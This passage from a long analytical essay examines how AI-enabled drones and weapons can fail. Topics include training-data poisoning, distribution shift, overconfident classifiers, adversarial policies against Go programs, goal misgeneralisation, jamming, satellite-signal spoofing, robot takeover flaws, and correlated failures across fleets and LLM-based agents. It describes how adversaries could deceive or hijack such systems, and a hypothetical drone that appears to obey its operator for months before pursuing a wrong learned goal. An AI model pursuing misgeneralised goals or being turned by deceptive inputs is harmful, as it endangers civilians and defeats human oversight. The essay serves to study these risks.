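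The photographs, names and habits that companies collect for advertising can also help an army identify and find someone. Khlaaf and colleagues fear that general models will connect this personal data with target lists, and that an enemy could extract some of it by querying the models. Limits on selling the data would not prevent this if companies could still sell models trained on it.

The traceability argument seems sound for any weapon built on a commercial model's weights. Their evidence is less clear on how often armed forces have used such models to choose targets. Their deadliest examples are Israel's Lavender and two related systems, which they acknowledge are not foundation models. The examples that do involve foundation models are mostly proposals and advertisements, including a suggestion that images made by OpenAI's DALL-E could help Pentagon computers "see" the battlefield. They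 also quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

American policy has since moved towards using more commercial and open-source AI. One aim of NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, is to "adapt commercial or open-source AI technologies", as quoted in Senator Gallego's (2026) letter to the defence secretary. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The quoted phrase could cover logistics software as well as weapons, but Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, is concerned about weapons. He asked how the Pentagon would stop an adversary from manipulating hastily fielded systems into killing American troops or civilians.

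Open-source models address part of the traceability problem. An army can keep its own copy, test it for as long as it likes and be sure that the supplier won't change it. But many developers publish a model's weights without the training data, so the army still wouldn't know which pictures the model learned from.

### Ukraine's battlefield data

One reply to Khlaaf and colleagues is that an army can train on its own footage, with annotators it knows and computers it controls, instead of depending on the open web. Ukraine has done much of this on a large scale. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* describes Avengers Labs as a curated collection that no single company could have assembled.

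Ukraine opened its data in stages during 2026. In January, it was working with the American data company Palantir to set up the Dataroom, a secure environment where Ukrainian companies could train and check their programs (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). By June, more than 100 companies were using it, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Ukraine made a general offer to allies in March, reached an agreement with Germany in April, and opened Avengers Labs to its own arms industry in August. On 24 August, it signed a deal that made Britain the first foreign partner on the platform (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). The Russian state-run outlet Ukraina.ru wrote in November that Denmark had also joined.

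Avengers Labs holds more than five million labelled frames showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, most of them from the DELTA battlefield software. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine anonymises the data, releases it after a delay, and doesn't let British companies download it. Instead, a company trains its own network inside the platform and takes away the finished weights. Up to a dozen British companies were to propose uses for the data.

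These controls make outside poisoning much harder. No stranger can buy a lapsed website and replace a frame after someone has labelled it, and the ministry could in principle trace every frame to a flight. An insider could still plant false items. The controls also cover only training done on the platform. If a company brings in a network that somebody else pretrained on web pictures, it also brings in any weakness that network has. Khlaaf and colleagues add that models built only for the military would still make mistakes, and that an enemy could still extract data from their answers.

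The collection may also be less varied than its size suggests. At 30 frames per second, five million consecutive frames would last about 46 hours. Annotators presumably chose frames from many flights, which would make them far more useful than 46 hours of continuous video, but the number of frames doesn't indicate how many different villages, seasons and civilian vehicles they show. Much larger amounts of raw footage are also in circulation. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone software on 500,000 hours of it, which would take an enormous staff to label by hand.

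The published performance figures come from interested parties and are difficult to interpret. Ukraine's defence ministry says that systems trained on its data help identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time, but this figure doesn't include the other objects the systems flagged. The head of a company that used Avengers Labs claims that false signals stayed below 5 per cent during training, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*. If he means that 5 per cent of non-targets set off an alarm, a square with 10 targets and 990 other objects would produce about 50 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones. If he means that 5 per cent of alarms were false, the figure depends on how many targets were in the test footage. Under either reading, the figure is reliable only if the labels are accurate.

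Some of these models go into weapons that search for targets. Tiền Phong's *Ukraine mở kho hơn 5 triệu video chiến trường*, another account of the New York Times report, explains that a soldier can choose a category such as tanks before launch, and the drone then searches for matching objects by itself. Most such drones still need a person to confirm the target, but both sides have reportedly used a small number that don't. Holovne v Ukraini adds that a Russian autonomous drone killed three people in a town in southern Ukraine in July. This account is more specific than the UN panel's account of the Kargu-2 in Libya, but confirming that software selected the victims would require the drone's own records.

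The platform's secrecy also makes some labelling faults harder to find. Companies train their programs without viewing the combat videos directly, so a developer whose program keeps flagging pickup trucks can't look through the training images and see that half the men in the pickups are carrying hay rather than weapons. The ministry's staff would have to check. They could publish error rates for each category, or let outside inspectors examine a sample, without releasing the whole archive.

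Russian troops have some influence over what the drones film, even though Russia can't edit the archive. If they put out inflatable tanks and annotators label them as real, programs trained on the footage will waste drones on decoys. If they move ammunition in white delivery vans and annotators correctly label those vans as military, the programs may learn to attack white delivery vans, including civilian ones.

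## How do learned policies fail outside the conditions they were trained in?

Even if annotators had labelled every training picture correctly and nobody had planted a false one, the drone over the farmland could still attack the wrong thing, because training only adjusts a program until it does well on the examples in the collection. It doesn't determine what the program will do with things missing from the collection, such as a snow-covered field, a new model of harvester or a tank under branches. Armed forces rarely publish how often their weapons fail in this way, so most of the evidence comes from image collections, simulated robots and games.

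### Changed conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training conditions and those it meets in use. A good average can hide the problem. If a model works in several conditions, such as clear weather and snow, then

overall error rate = Σ (share of condition k) × (error rate in condition k)

Suppose the drone's image program misidentifies 2 per cent of objects in clear weather and 40 per cent in snow, and 1 per cent of the test pictures show snow. Its error rate in tests is 2.4 per cent. If 60 per cent of the drone's flights in January are over snow, the program's error rate that month is about 25 per cent, although its weights haven't changed.

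An enemy can use camouflage to make its vehicles look different from those a detector was trained on. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how accurately a detector identifies and locates objects. The score was 86.6 for uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 for vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, which hides a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. Most of the test photographs were close-ups from the ground, so the vehicles were still easy to see. The detector mainly struggled to tell similar types apart, including the Russian T-90 and the American M1A2 tanks. A drone that relied on such a detector to recognise friendly tanks could attack its own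 side.

Weather can reduce a detector's accuracy even more. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) simulated aerial images of a city in rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves. They trained a detector on 1,000 clear-weather images. On new clear-weather images, it found 62 per cent of the objects, and 75 per cent of its detections were correct. On three sets of images with mixed weather, the share of correct detections fell to 50, 35 and 16 per cent.

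*Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested programs that look for drones in the sky and found that bad weather mostly caused missed drones rather than false detections. Snow lowered the programs' scores by 8 to 12 points, depending on how closely the box they drew had to fit the drone. If the farmland drone failed in the same way, fog would usually protect the tanks rather than endanger the tractors. But missed detections can also be dangerous. If the drone is programmed to hold fire when it detects people near the target, it could fire on the target because it failed to detect them.

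Learned policies that choose movements can be just as fragile as programs that only recognise objects. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models on simulated robot arms that handle groceries and bowls, changing one thing at a time, such as the lighting, the camera position or the arm's starting pose. One model, π0, succeeded in 94 per cent of the original tasks but only 16 per cent after changes to the camera and 7 per cent after changes to the starting pose. The paper calls the changes modest, which is debatable for the camera, since some versions doubled its distance or swung it far around the table. Still, a person could have done the tasks from any of those camera positions.

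Newer models do better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a model that succeeds in 87.8 per cent of the changed tasks, compared with 69.6 per cent for the best ready-made model in Fei and colleagues' benchmark. But it succeeds in 98.2 per cent of the original tasks, so it still fails almost seven times as often when the tasks are changed, and shifts in viewpoint remain a weakness. These percentages can't be applied to drones, but a policy that steers a drone from camera images would also depend on viewpoint, which changes constantly during a dive.

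### Accidental cues

A shift is especially harmful if the program has learned to rely on something that happened to accompany its targets. The best-known example is a story about tanks, and *The Future of Neural Networks* (2012) presents one version of it as fact. In that version, scientists had 100 photographs of tanks hidden behind trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a network on half of the pictures, and it sorted the other half perfectly. Photographs from another source then showed that the network had learned to recognise the weather, because the tank pictures came from a sunny day and the others from a cloudy one.

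The story is probably apocryphal. People have repeated it for decades with varying details, and nobody seems to have traced it to a documented experiment. But it illustrates a real weakness of testing, because testing on a held-back half of a collection can't expose a cue that is present throughout the collection.

Better evidence comes from a maze game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In training, a program received a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Colour and shape had always gone together in training, so the reward contained no information about which mattered.

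*Quantum-Tunnelling Oscillators for Cognitive Modelling and Neural Computation* (2026) reports that two kinds of image classifier mistook a fire engine and a lorry with a red cab for military vehicles. Some training pictures of tanks and artillery showed a red flame from the gun, so the classifiers may have learned to treat red as a sign of a military vehicle. The paper notes that its image collection is too small for firm conclusions. A drone with this fault would be most dangerous just after a strike, when fire engines are on the road.

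### High confidence in wrong answers

The drone's scores often don't drop when it meets something unfamiliar, so many of these mistakes get past its threshold of 0.85. The scores of a typical classifier add up to 1, so if its only categories are "armoured vehicle", "lorry" and "tractor", it has to divide the whole score among them even for a machine it has never seen. A new potato harvester that looks slightly like a tank and not at all like the other two may therefore score 0.95 for "armoured vehicle".

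A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1

Engineers usually measure the deviation from this by sorting predictions into groups with similar confidence. The expected calibration error is

Σ (share of predictions in group b) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image models on four collections of satellite and aerial pictures. On clean pictures, the models were right 84 per cent of the time on average, and their calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was under 0.04. Artificial cloud cut average accuracy to 34 per cent at a middling level and 15 per cent under full cover. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable because solid cloud hides the ground, but the models' confidence did not fall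 nearly as far. Under full cover, the calibration error ranged from 0.32 for the best model to 0.82 for the worst, and almost all the models were overconfident. Models that other developers had pretrained on satellite and aerial images became more overconfident than those pretrained on ordinary photographs, even though a manufacturer might well have chosen the specialised models as the safer option.

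Temperature scaling, a common repair, divides the program's raw outputs by a constant T before converting them into scores. With two categories and a T of 2, a score of 0.91 becomes 0.76. Lehmann and colleagues chose T using clean pictures, as engineers would have to do before sending a drone somewhere they have no pictures of. Temperature scaling couldn't make up for the effect of the cloud, and neither could averaging the outputs of five classifiers. A more complex statistical method roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud, but tripled it on clean pictures.

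Recalibration has had more encouraging results. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found that it reduced overconfidence in programs that locate objects in three dimensions. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews an experiment with foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved the confidence scores, although the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. Recalibration would be useful in a weapon, because a drone would hold fire if fog lowered its confidence score below its threshold for firing. But according to the review, a threshold chosen on familiar data doesn't guarantee any particular rate of missed objects in fog.

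*Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which studies how programs detect tiny people in infrared drone images, shows that even the calibration error depends on whether engineers average over images or over detections. Suppose a program is overconfident by 0.30 on each of nine images that contain one person, and by only 0.02 on a tenth image that shows a crowd of 91 people. Its average error is 0.27 over images but 0.05 over detections. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the smaller number, even though the program is badly overconfident about people who appear alone.

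Confidence is even harder to interpret when a policy produces movements. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) estimated a simulated robot's chance of success from the probabilities it gave to its chosen movements. They treat this estimate as only a rough guide, and found the robots overconfident about some kinds of movement and underconfident about others. A drone's policy might give a left turn a probability of 0.99 because human pilots nearly always turned left in similar training footage. That probability would be little evidence that the vehicle on the left was a lawful target.

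### Inputs made to deceive

A deceptive input, in the narrower sense, exploits a weakness that the program has and people don't, whereas ordinary camouflage makes a tank harder for both to see. Unlike data poisoning, a deceptive input doesn't require access to the training data.

The clearest measurements of how learned policies fail in unfamiliar conditions come from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a program far stronger than the best human players. The opponent didn't play Go well, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games by leading KataGo into serious blunders, mostly involving stones arranged in a ring. Human experts learned to beat KataGo in the same way without a computer's help.

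KataGo's developer then added such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the improved program never lost to the original attacker. But after further training, the attacker won 92 per cent of its games with a slight variation on its original method. That training took 8 per cent of the computing power that had gone into the defence. They also tried nine rounds of training the attacker and defender in turn. A new attacker still beat the final defender in 81 per cent of games when the defender had a moderate amount of computation for each move. Using a different type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either.

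An image program should be harder to defend than a Go program in some ways, because an enemy can paint, cover or light a vehicle in countless ways, while a Go player can only place a stone on a free point. But the Go attackers could practise against a copy of the program as often as they liked. An enemy could get similar access by recovering an intact drone, though encryption would make this harder, or by downloading the same open-source model if the manufacturer had started from one. A pattern that fools the program on a computer screen may still fail outdoors, where distance and light keep changing.

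An enemy might make a tank register as a tractor to protect it, or make a bus register as a tank so that the drone kills civilians and its owner takes the blame.

### The wrong goal, pursued skilfully

The boat in CoastRunners circled a lagoon because its reward was badly chosen. A program can also learn the wrong goal from a good reward, a failure that Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation. The program keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal its trainers did not intend.

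Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past monsters and pits to reach a coin. The program earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched what the trainers wanted. But in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the program usually ran past it and continued skilfully to the end. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin in every training level, and was apparently easier to learn.

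Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour, so the term can apply to a program that has no wishes. They compare two explanations of the program's path, one in which it acts to increase some reward and one in which it follows an arbitrary rule. If the first fits better but the program collects little of the intended reward, it has misgeneralised. More than one goal can fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun program, for instance, might have been heading for the wall at the end, although further experiments gave more support to "go right".

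In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the program to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a method that learned the right goal even though every training coin was at the end of its level. This program kept learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, but received no rewards there. That would be a problem for a weapon, because Lundgren and Wood doubt that anyone could properly test one that keeps learning in use.

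*LIBERO-Plus* reports a similar failure in newer and much larger models. Fei and colleagues changed an instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, which was also on the table. Success dropped almost to zero, and the robots tended to reach for the soup. On a set of simple tasks, one model did about as well with no instruction as with one. This casts doubt on some of the good scores. The 2026 model in *ΔWAM* succeeds in 91 per cent of tasks with reworded instructions, but the target stays the same, so a robot that ignored the words could still succeed.

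If target vehicles in the simulator always stood at the end of a track, a drone could learn to fly to the end of the track rather than to find the vehicles. Over real farmland, it might then fly expertly to the end of a track and strike whatever was parked there, usually a car belonging to the farmhouse. It could also seem to obey an operator for months if the orders happened to match what it had learned to do, and then ignore the first order to attack something else. Langosco and colleagues think such failures may be more dangerous than incompetence. That seems right for a weapon, because a drone that skilfully pursues the wrong target is likely to hit it, whereas one that loses its way in fog usually hits a field.

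### What a clean test record can show

Testing finds common errors quickly, but it can't easily rule out rare ones. Let p be the unknown probability that the drone attacks something protected in a single trial, and suppose it passes n independent trials without doing so. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95 per cent bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

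(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

If a drone makes no errors in 3,000 trials, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000. An army that then used it in 10,000 similar situations could still see ten wrongful attacks without contradicting the test results. Showing with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 trials without an error. A single error in n trials would raise the upper bound on the error rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

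The trials also have to be independent. If 3,000 test images come from 30 flights over the same field, they may provide little more evidence than 30 trials, and 30 trials without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 10 per cent.

The bound holds only for the mixture of conditions in the tests. If 60 of the 3,000 trials took place in snow, the bound for snow alone is 3/60, or 5 per cent. Testing each condition separately isn't enough either, because Fei and colleagues found that pairs of changes reduced a robot's performance more than its results for the single changes would predict. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations, and testing each combination 3,000 times would take about three million trials.

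A system's operational design domain is the range of conditions it is built for. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes checking such a domain as very challenging and an open research question. The paper suggests that a system could warn its users when it reaches the edge of this domain, but notes that the edge may be hard to detect.

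Random tests can bound a drone's average failure rate over many situations, but that bound is almost meaningless against an enemy who adapts and looks for the worst one. A drone that fails in 1 of every 10,000 situations has a 74 per cent chance of passing 3,000 random trials. All the drones with the same weights have the same flaw, so an enemy who discovers the situation that causes the failure can recreate it wherever they fly and raise the failure rate to nearly 100 per cent.

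In the Go experiments, the improved KataGo won every game against the original attacker. A million more wins would have lowered the statistical upper bound on its rate of losing to that attacker to 3 in a million. The retrained attacker still beat it 92 per cent of the time. An army should hire people to attack its own drones before the enemy does, but if they find no weakness, that is only weak evidence that a different attacker would find none.

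### Measured gains from the remedies

Researchers have tested several remedies for distribution shift. In the table, the scores from Stein and colleagues are mean average precision, those from Fei and colleagues are the percentage of tasks completed, and those from Ngu and colleagues are the percentage of detections that were correct.

| Remedy | Study | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions, no remedy | Changed conditions, with remedy |
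|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial camouflage in training pictures | Stein and colleagues | 86.6 | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| More varied robot training | Fei and colleagues | 97.6 | 67.9 | 79.5 |
| Second camera on the robot's wrist (viewpoint changes) | Fei and colleagues | 95.3 | 16.8 | 59.7 |
| Rules that discard doubtful detections | Ngu and colleagues | 75 | 16 | 54 |

All four helped a good deal, but none restored the original performance.

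Varied training data works best when engineers can foresee a change and imitate it well. Stein and colleagues used an image generator to add camouflage to their training photographs, which recovered a little under half of the lost score. Even crude black bars across the vehicles raised the score to 62.6. But the generator imitated multi-spectral camouflage poorly, and the score for that type fell slightly, from 75.4 to 70.9, though results varied enough between runs that this could be chance. A version tuned on 14 real examples did better. Fei and colleagues added more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, which almost eliminated the problem with camera positions, but success after a change in the arm's starting pose rose only from 22 to 30 per cent.

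A second sensor can help when the first one fails. Some of the two-camera robots in *LIBERO-Plus* still completed between 43 and 67 per cent of their tasks after Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera. For drones, the obvious addition is a thermal camera. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) tested the detection of military objects in greyscale, thermal, night-vision and obscured versions of drone images, but it didn't measure how much a drone gains by combining these kinds of image.

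If two sensors each raised a false alarm for 1 per cent of harmless objects, and did so independently, both would raise one for only 1 in 10,000. But their mistakes are related, as accidental matches with a target profile are, so they are both wrong about the same object more often than that. Requiring both sensors to agree also means that the drone misses any tank that either fails to recognise.

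A drone could also carry software that detects unfamiliar conditions. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) evaluates such monitors on both whether they detect a shift and how long they take. The delay matters for a weapon because a monitor that needs 600 frames to detect a shift takes 20 seconds at 30 frames per second, and the drone may have hit something by then.

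Ngu and colleagues instead checked individual detections against learned rules, such as one that pedestrians and vehicles should not overlap. In the worst weather set, the rules removed most of the false detections made by the detector trained in clear weather, while the share of real objects it found fell only from 14 to 13 per cent. But only 54 per cent of its remaining detections were correct. The rules barely helped detectors trained in bad weather, whose detections on the same images were already correct 40 to 46 per cent of the time.

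For an attack drone, the most attractive remedy is to hold fire when the model is unsure, because a drone that doesn't attack can't kill the wrong person. This is less attractive for a ship's gun, because an incoming missile may hit the ship if the gun holds fire. The remedy also works only if the model is unsure when it is wrong. Lehmann and colleagues found that setting aside models' least confident answers did not prevent mistakes that the models made confidently. Limits that don't depend on the model's confidence are safer, such as a ban on attacks when a separate instrument measures fog, but engineers can set them only for dangers they have thought of and can measure.

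An enemy can also exploit a cautious drone. If the drone holds fire whenever a vehicle looks unusual, enemy crews will make their tanks look unusual. The commanders using the drone may then want a less cautious one, just as they might ask for a broader target profile.

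## What does connecting weapons to networks and the internet add to the risk?

An operator who sees the farmland drone diving at a potato harvester can stop it only if the drone still receives commands. But the enemy may jam the data link that carries those commands, or use it to send false signals or take control of the drone. Removing the radio avoids most of these dangers, but then nobody can call the drone back when the scouts realise that the vehicles in the square belong to farmers.

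The risk depends largely on what the drone does when it loses contact. If it is designed to attack unless ordered to stop, jamming takes away the operator's only means of preventing a mistake. If it is designed to attack only while it keeps receiving permission, jamming makes it hold fire. The second design is safer for the farmers, but it lets an enemy with a jammer stop every drone within range from attacking, so an army that faces heavy jamming has a strong reason to choose the first.

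### Jamming and onboard autonomy

A jammer drowns out a drone's commands with noise. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance from the transmitter, so at the drone's antenna

strength of commands / strength of noise = (P₁/P₂) × (d₂/d₁)²

where P₁ and d₁ are the power and distance of the operator's transmitter, and P₂ and d₂ are those of the jammer. Suppose both transmit with the same power, and the jammer stands beside a target 10 kilometres from the operator. Halfway there, the drone receives commands and noise equally strongly. When it is 500 metres from the target, the noise is about 360 times as strong as the commands. Real links can tolerate a lot of noise, and hills or houses can block a signal without any jammer. Still, a link usually gets worse as the drone approaches the enemy, so the operator is most likely to lose it just when a last check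 would be most useful.

CSIS describes this dependence on an operator as the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, most of which crash or drift off course without a link. The obvious remedy is onboard software, which has to do more the farther the jamming reaches. At 25 metres per second, a drone that loses its link 500 metres from the target flies alone for 20 seconds. Terminal guidance can steer it for that long because the operator has already marked a vehicle. If the link fails 5 kilometres out, the drone flies alone for 200 seconds. The operator may not have seen a target yet, and a lorry that scouts reported could have driven 2 kilometres in that time, so the software would have to search for it. Stronger jamming can therefore lead an army to adopt software that selects targets as well as steering the drone, even if no commander set out to buy an autonomous weapon.

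Armies have other ways to deal with jamming. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer can't affect, though the cable limits their range and sometimes snags. An army can also use a radio link that is harder to jam, such as Starlink's satellite link.

### An outage across the whole front

*Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (Hunder, 2025) reports that Ukraine's forces relied heavily on thousands of Starlink terminals because the system had resisted jamming and espionage, but it failed on the night of 24 July 2025. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote at 10.41 p.m. that Starlink was down "across the entire front". It came back about two and a half hours later.

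*Starlink back online overnight* (Protz, 2025) quotes a Starlink vice president who blamed the Starlink outage on a failure of the internal software services that run the core network. Russia did not cause it. The outage affected tens of thousands of users around the world, perhaps including Russian units, since Ukrainian officials say that Russian troops also use Starlink widely. *Frontline without internet* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) describes a second major outage within two months.

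A Ukrainian drone commander quoted by Polskie Radio postponed several missions, which is the safe response. According to Brovdi, other crews carried out combat missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance. He didn't say what those missions were, and flying without video towards the fixed coordinates of an ammunition depot is very different from following a lorry on a public road without it. None of these accounts includes a drone hitting the wrong target because of the outage. The outage is therefore good evidence that a shared link can fail everywhere at once, but not that such a failure kills civilians.

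Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded a Ukrainian system that combines video from thousands of drone crews, told Hunder that relying on cloud services to command units was a "huge risk". He wants local communication systems that work without the internet.

A network's owner can also cut off service on purpose. Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* cites a Reuters finding that Elon Musk ordered Starlink coverage cut over parts of Ukraine in 2022, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive. Sidharth Kaushal, a defence researcher quoted in Reuters' *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025), explains that sea drones use the antennas for guidance and to send the video that operators use to classify targets. A sea drone that carried on after such a cut would have only its own software to distinguish a warship from a ferry.

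### False signals

A drone that loses a signal can usually detect the loss and follow the instructions its designers gave it for that case. A false signal is harder to deal with because nothing appears to be wrong. In 2013, Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated this by sending counterfeit satellite-navigation signals to the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with its owner's permission. The bridge instruments indicated that the yacht was drifting off course, so the crew corrected the heading. The yacht then turned onto a new course while the electronic chart still showed it travelling in a straight line, and no alarm went off.

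The yacht was a civilian ship, and the encrypted signals that armed forces use are much harder to counterfeit. But many cheap drones carry civilian receivers. The farmland drone may attack only inside a set square, which is one of the few limits that doesn't depend on its image program. If counterfeit signals shift its estimated position by 6 kilometres, it will search a different square of the same size, perhaps one with a town in it, while its software registers that it is inside the permitted area. A drone that also compares its camera picture with stored maps might detect the error.

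False signals can also arise without an enemy. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 while responding to a false missile track that radar interference had created. A network can make such a mistake worse by passing the false track to units whose own sensors show nothing unusual.

### Robots that strangers could control

The third danger is that somebody else takes control of the machine. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes flaws that the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed in September 2025. The flaws affected two models of robot dog and two models of humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, and gave an attacker within Bluetooth range complete control. The researchers said that one compromised robot could then find and compromise others nearby without human help.

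If each compromised robot took over one more every ten minutes, their number would double each time and grow from one to more than 1,000 in 100 minutes. That is an upper limit for a crowded warehouse. Bluetooth works only over short distances, so the spread would be much slower among robots scattered over a battlefield. The demonstration that Makris and Finisterre published only restarted a robot, and IEEE Spectrum doesn't report that anyone has taken over a fleet.

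These robots were commercial products, and a competent arms manufacturer would protect its products better, but some features of the case could recur with weapons. One flaw affected four models because Unitree used the same software in all of them. Makris warned that an attacker could also stop a robot from accepting new software, which would block the repair. The researchers first contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped answering in July. After the researchers went public, it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

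The Unitree case also shows that keeping a weapon off the internet only partly protects it. A nearby attacker could exploit the September flaws without an internet connection. An apparent backdoor in an older Unitree robot dog allowed anyone to spy on customers around the world, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). Disconnecting that robot from the internet would have helped a great deal. A closed network mainly limits potential attackers to people who can get near the weapon or into its supply chain.

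### A thousand drones with one fault

Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones, and each has a 0.001 probability of attacking something protected. The expected number of wrongful attacks is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, whether or not the drones' errors are correlated, but the range of likely outcomes depends almost entirely on that correlation.

If the errors are independent, the probability of exactly k wrongful attacks is close to

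e⁻¹ / k!

This gives a 37 per cent chance of no wrongful attacks, a 37 per cent chance of one and an 18 per cent chance of two. The chance of more than ten is about 1 in 100 million. If all the drones instead share every error, there is a 999 in 1,000 chance of no wrongful attacks and a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 1,000 drones attack something protected. This is an extreme case of common-mode failure, in which many units fail at once because they share a model, a data source or a network.

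An army could also divide the drones into ten groups of 100 and give each group its own software. If the drones in each group share every error but the groups err independently, the results lie between those for fully shared errors and those for fully independent ones.

| How the drones share errors | Expected wrongful attacks | Chance of more than ten | Size of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
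| Not at all | 1 | about 1 in 100 million | none |
| Within ten separate groups | 1 | about 1 in 100 | usually 100 drones |
| Across the whole fleet | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 drones |

Dividing the fleet makes a serious failure about ten times more likely but a tenth as large. That is probably a good tradeoff, because an army can investigate after 100 wrongful attacks and ground the other groups.

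Real drones share some errors and not others. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two drones, n their number and p the error rate, then

variance of the number of errors = n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 1,000 drones, even a correlation of 0.01 between their errors makes the variance about 11 times as large as it would be if the errors were independent. Tests on a few drones would almost certainly miss such a weak correlation.

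An average of one error per launch is less harmful when the errors come one at a time. If the army launches 1,000 drones every day, independent errors cause about one wrongful attack a day, and the army will probably notice the problem within a week. If the drones share all their errors, everything may go well for months, and the first sign of trouble would be 1,000 wrongful attacks in one day. The chance of at least one such day in a year is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31 per cent.

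Drones that run on the same model weights share faults even with their radios off. A network adds other ways for many drones to go wrong together, such as a faulty update, a false target report or an outage. CSIS counts around 400 types of drone in Ukrainian service. That variety should protect Ukraine against a fault in any one design, but it did not stop many different drones from losing the same satellite service at once in July 2025. The US Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, has praised Ukraine's Delta software for integrating every drone, sensor and weapon into "just one single network". This integration is a great advantage while the network works, but the harm could be widespread if somebody corrupted its data.

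Shared faults also weaken attempts to check one machine against another. If three drones each misclassify an object with probability 0.1, and do so independently, at least two of them will be wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

A majority vote therefore removes almost three quarters of the errors. But if all three run the same image program and see the object from the same side, they make the same mistake and the vote removes none. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this problem "monoculture collapse" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They write about office software built on language models. In one of their invented examples, five fraud-detection programs all miss the same scheme because developers adapted them from the same model, and the programs' agreement reassures the managers. Reid and colleagues add that programs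 from different developers may still fail together if they learned from overlapping data. Such overlap would also make the ten groups of drones less independent than we assumed in the table.

In another of their examples, a forecasting program misreads 10,500 units as 105,000. A second program then orders the materials, a third rearranges the factory and a fourth books the lorries, all without checking the figure. A drone could start a similar chain by reporting a tractor as a tank, if planning software accepted the report, assigned five drones to the "tank" and counted each one's arrival as further confirmation.

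### Automated systems that react to each other

Besides jamming or deceiving a weapon, an enemy may have automated weapons of its own. Two systems that each work as designed can together produce a result that neither side wants. Writers often compare this to the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010.

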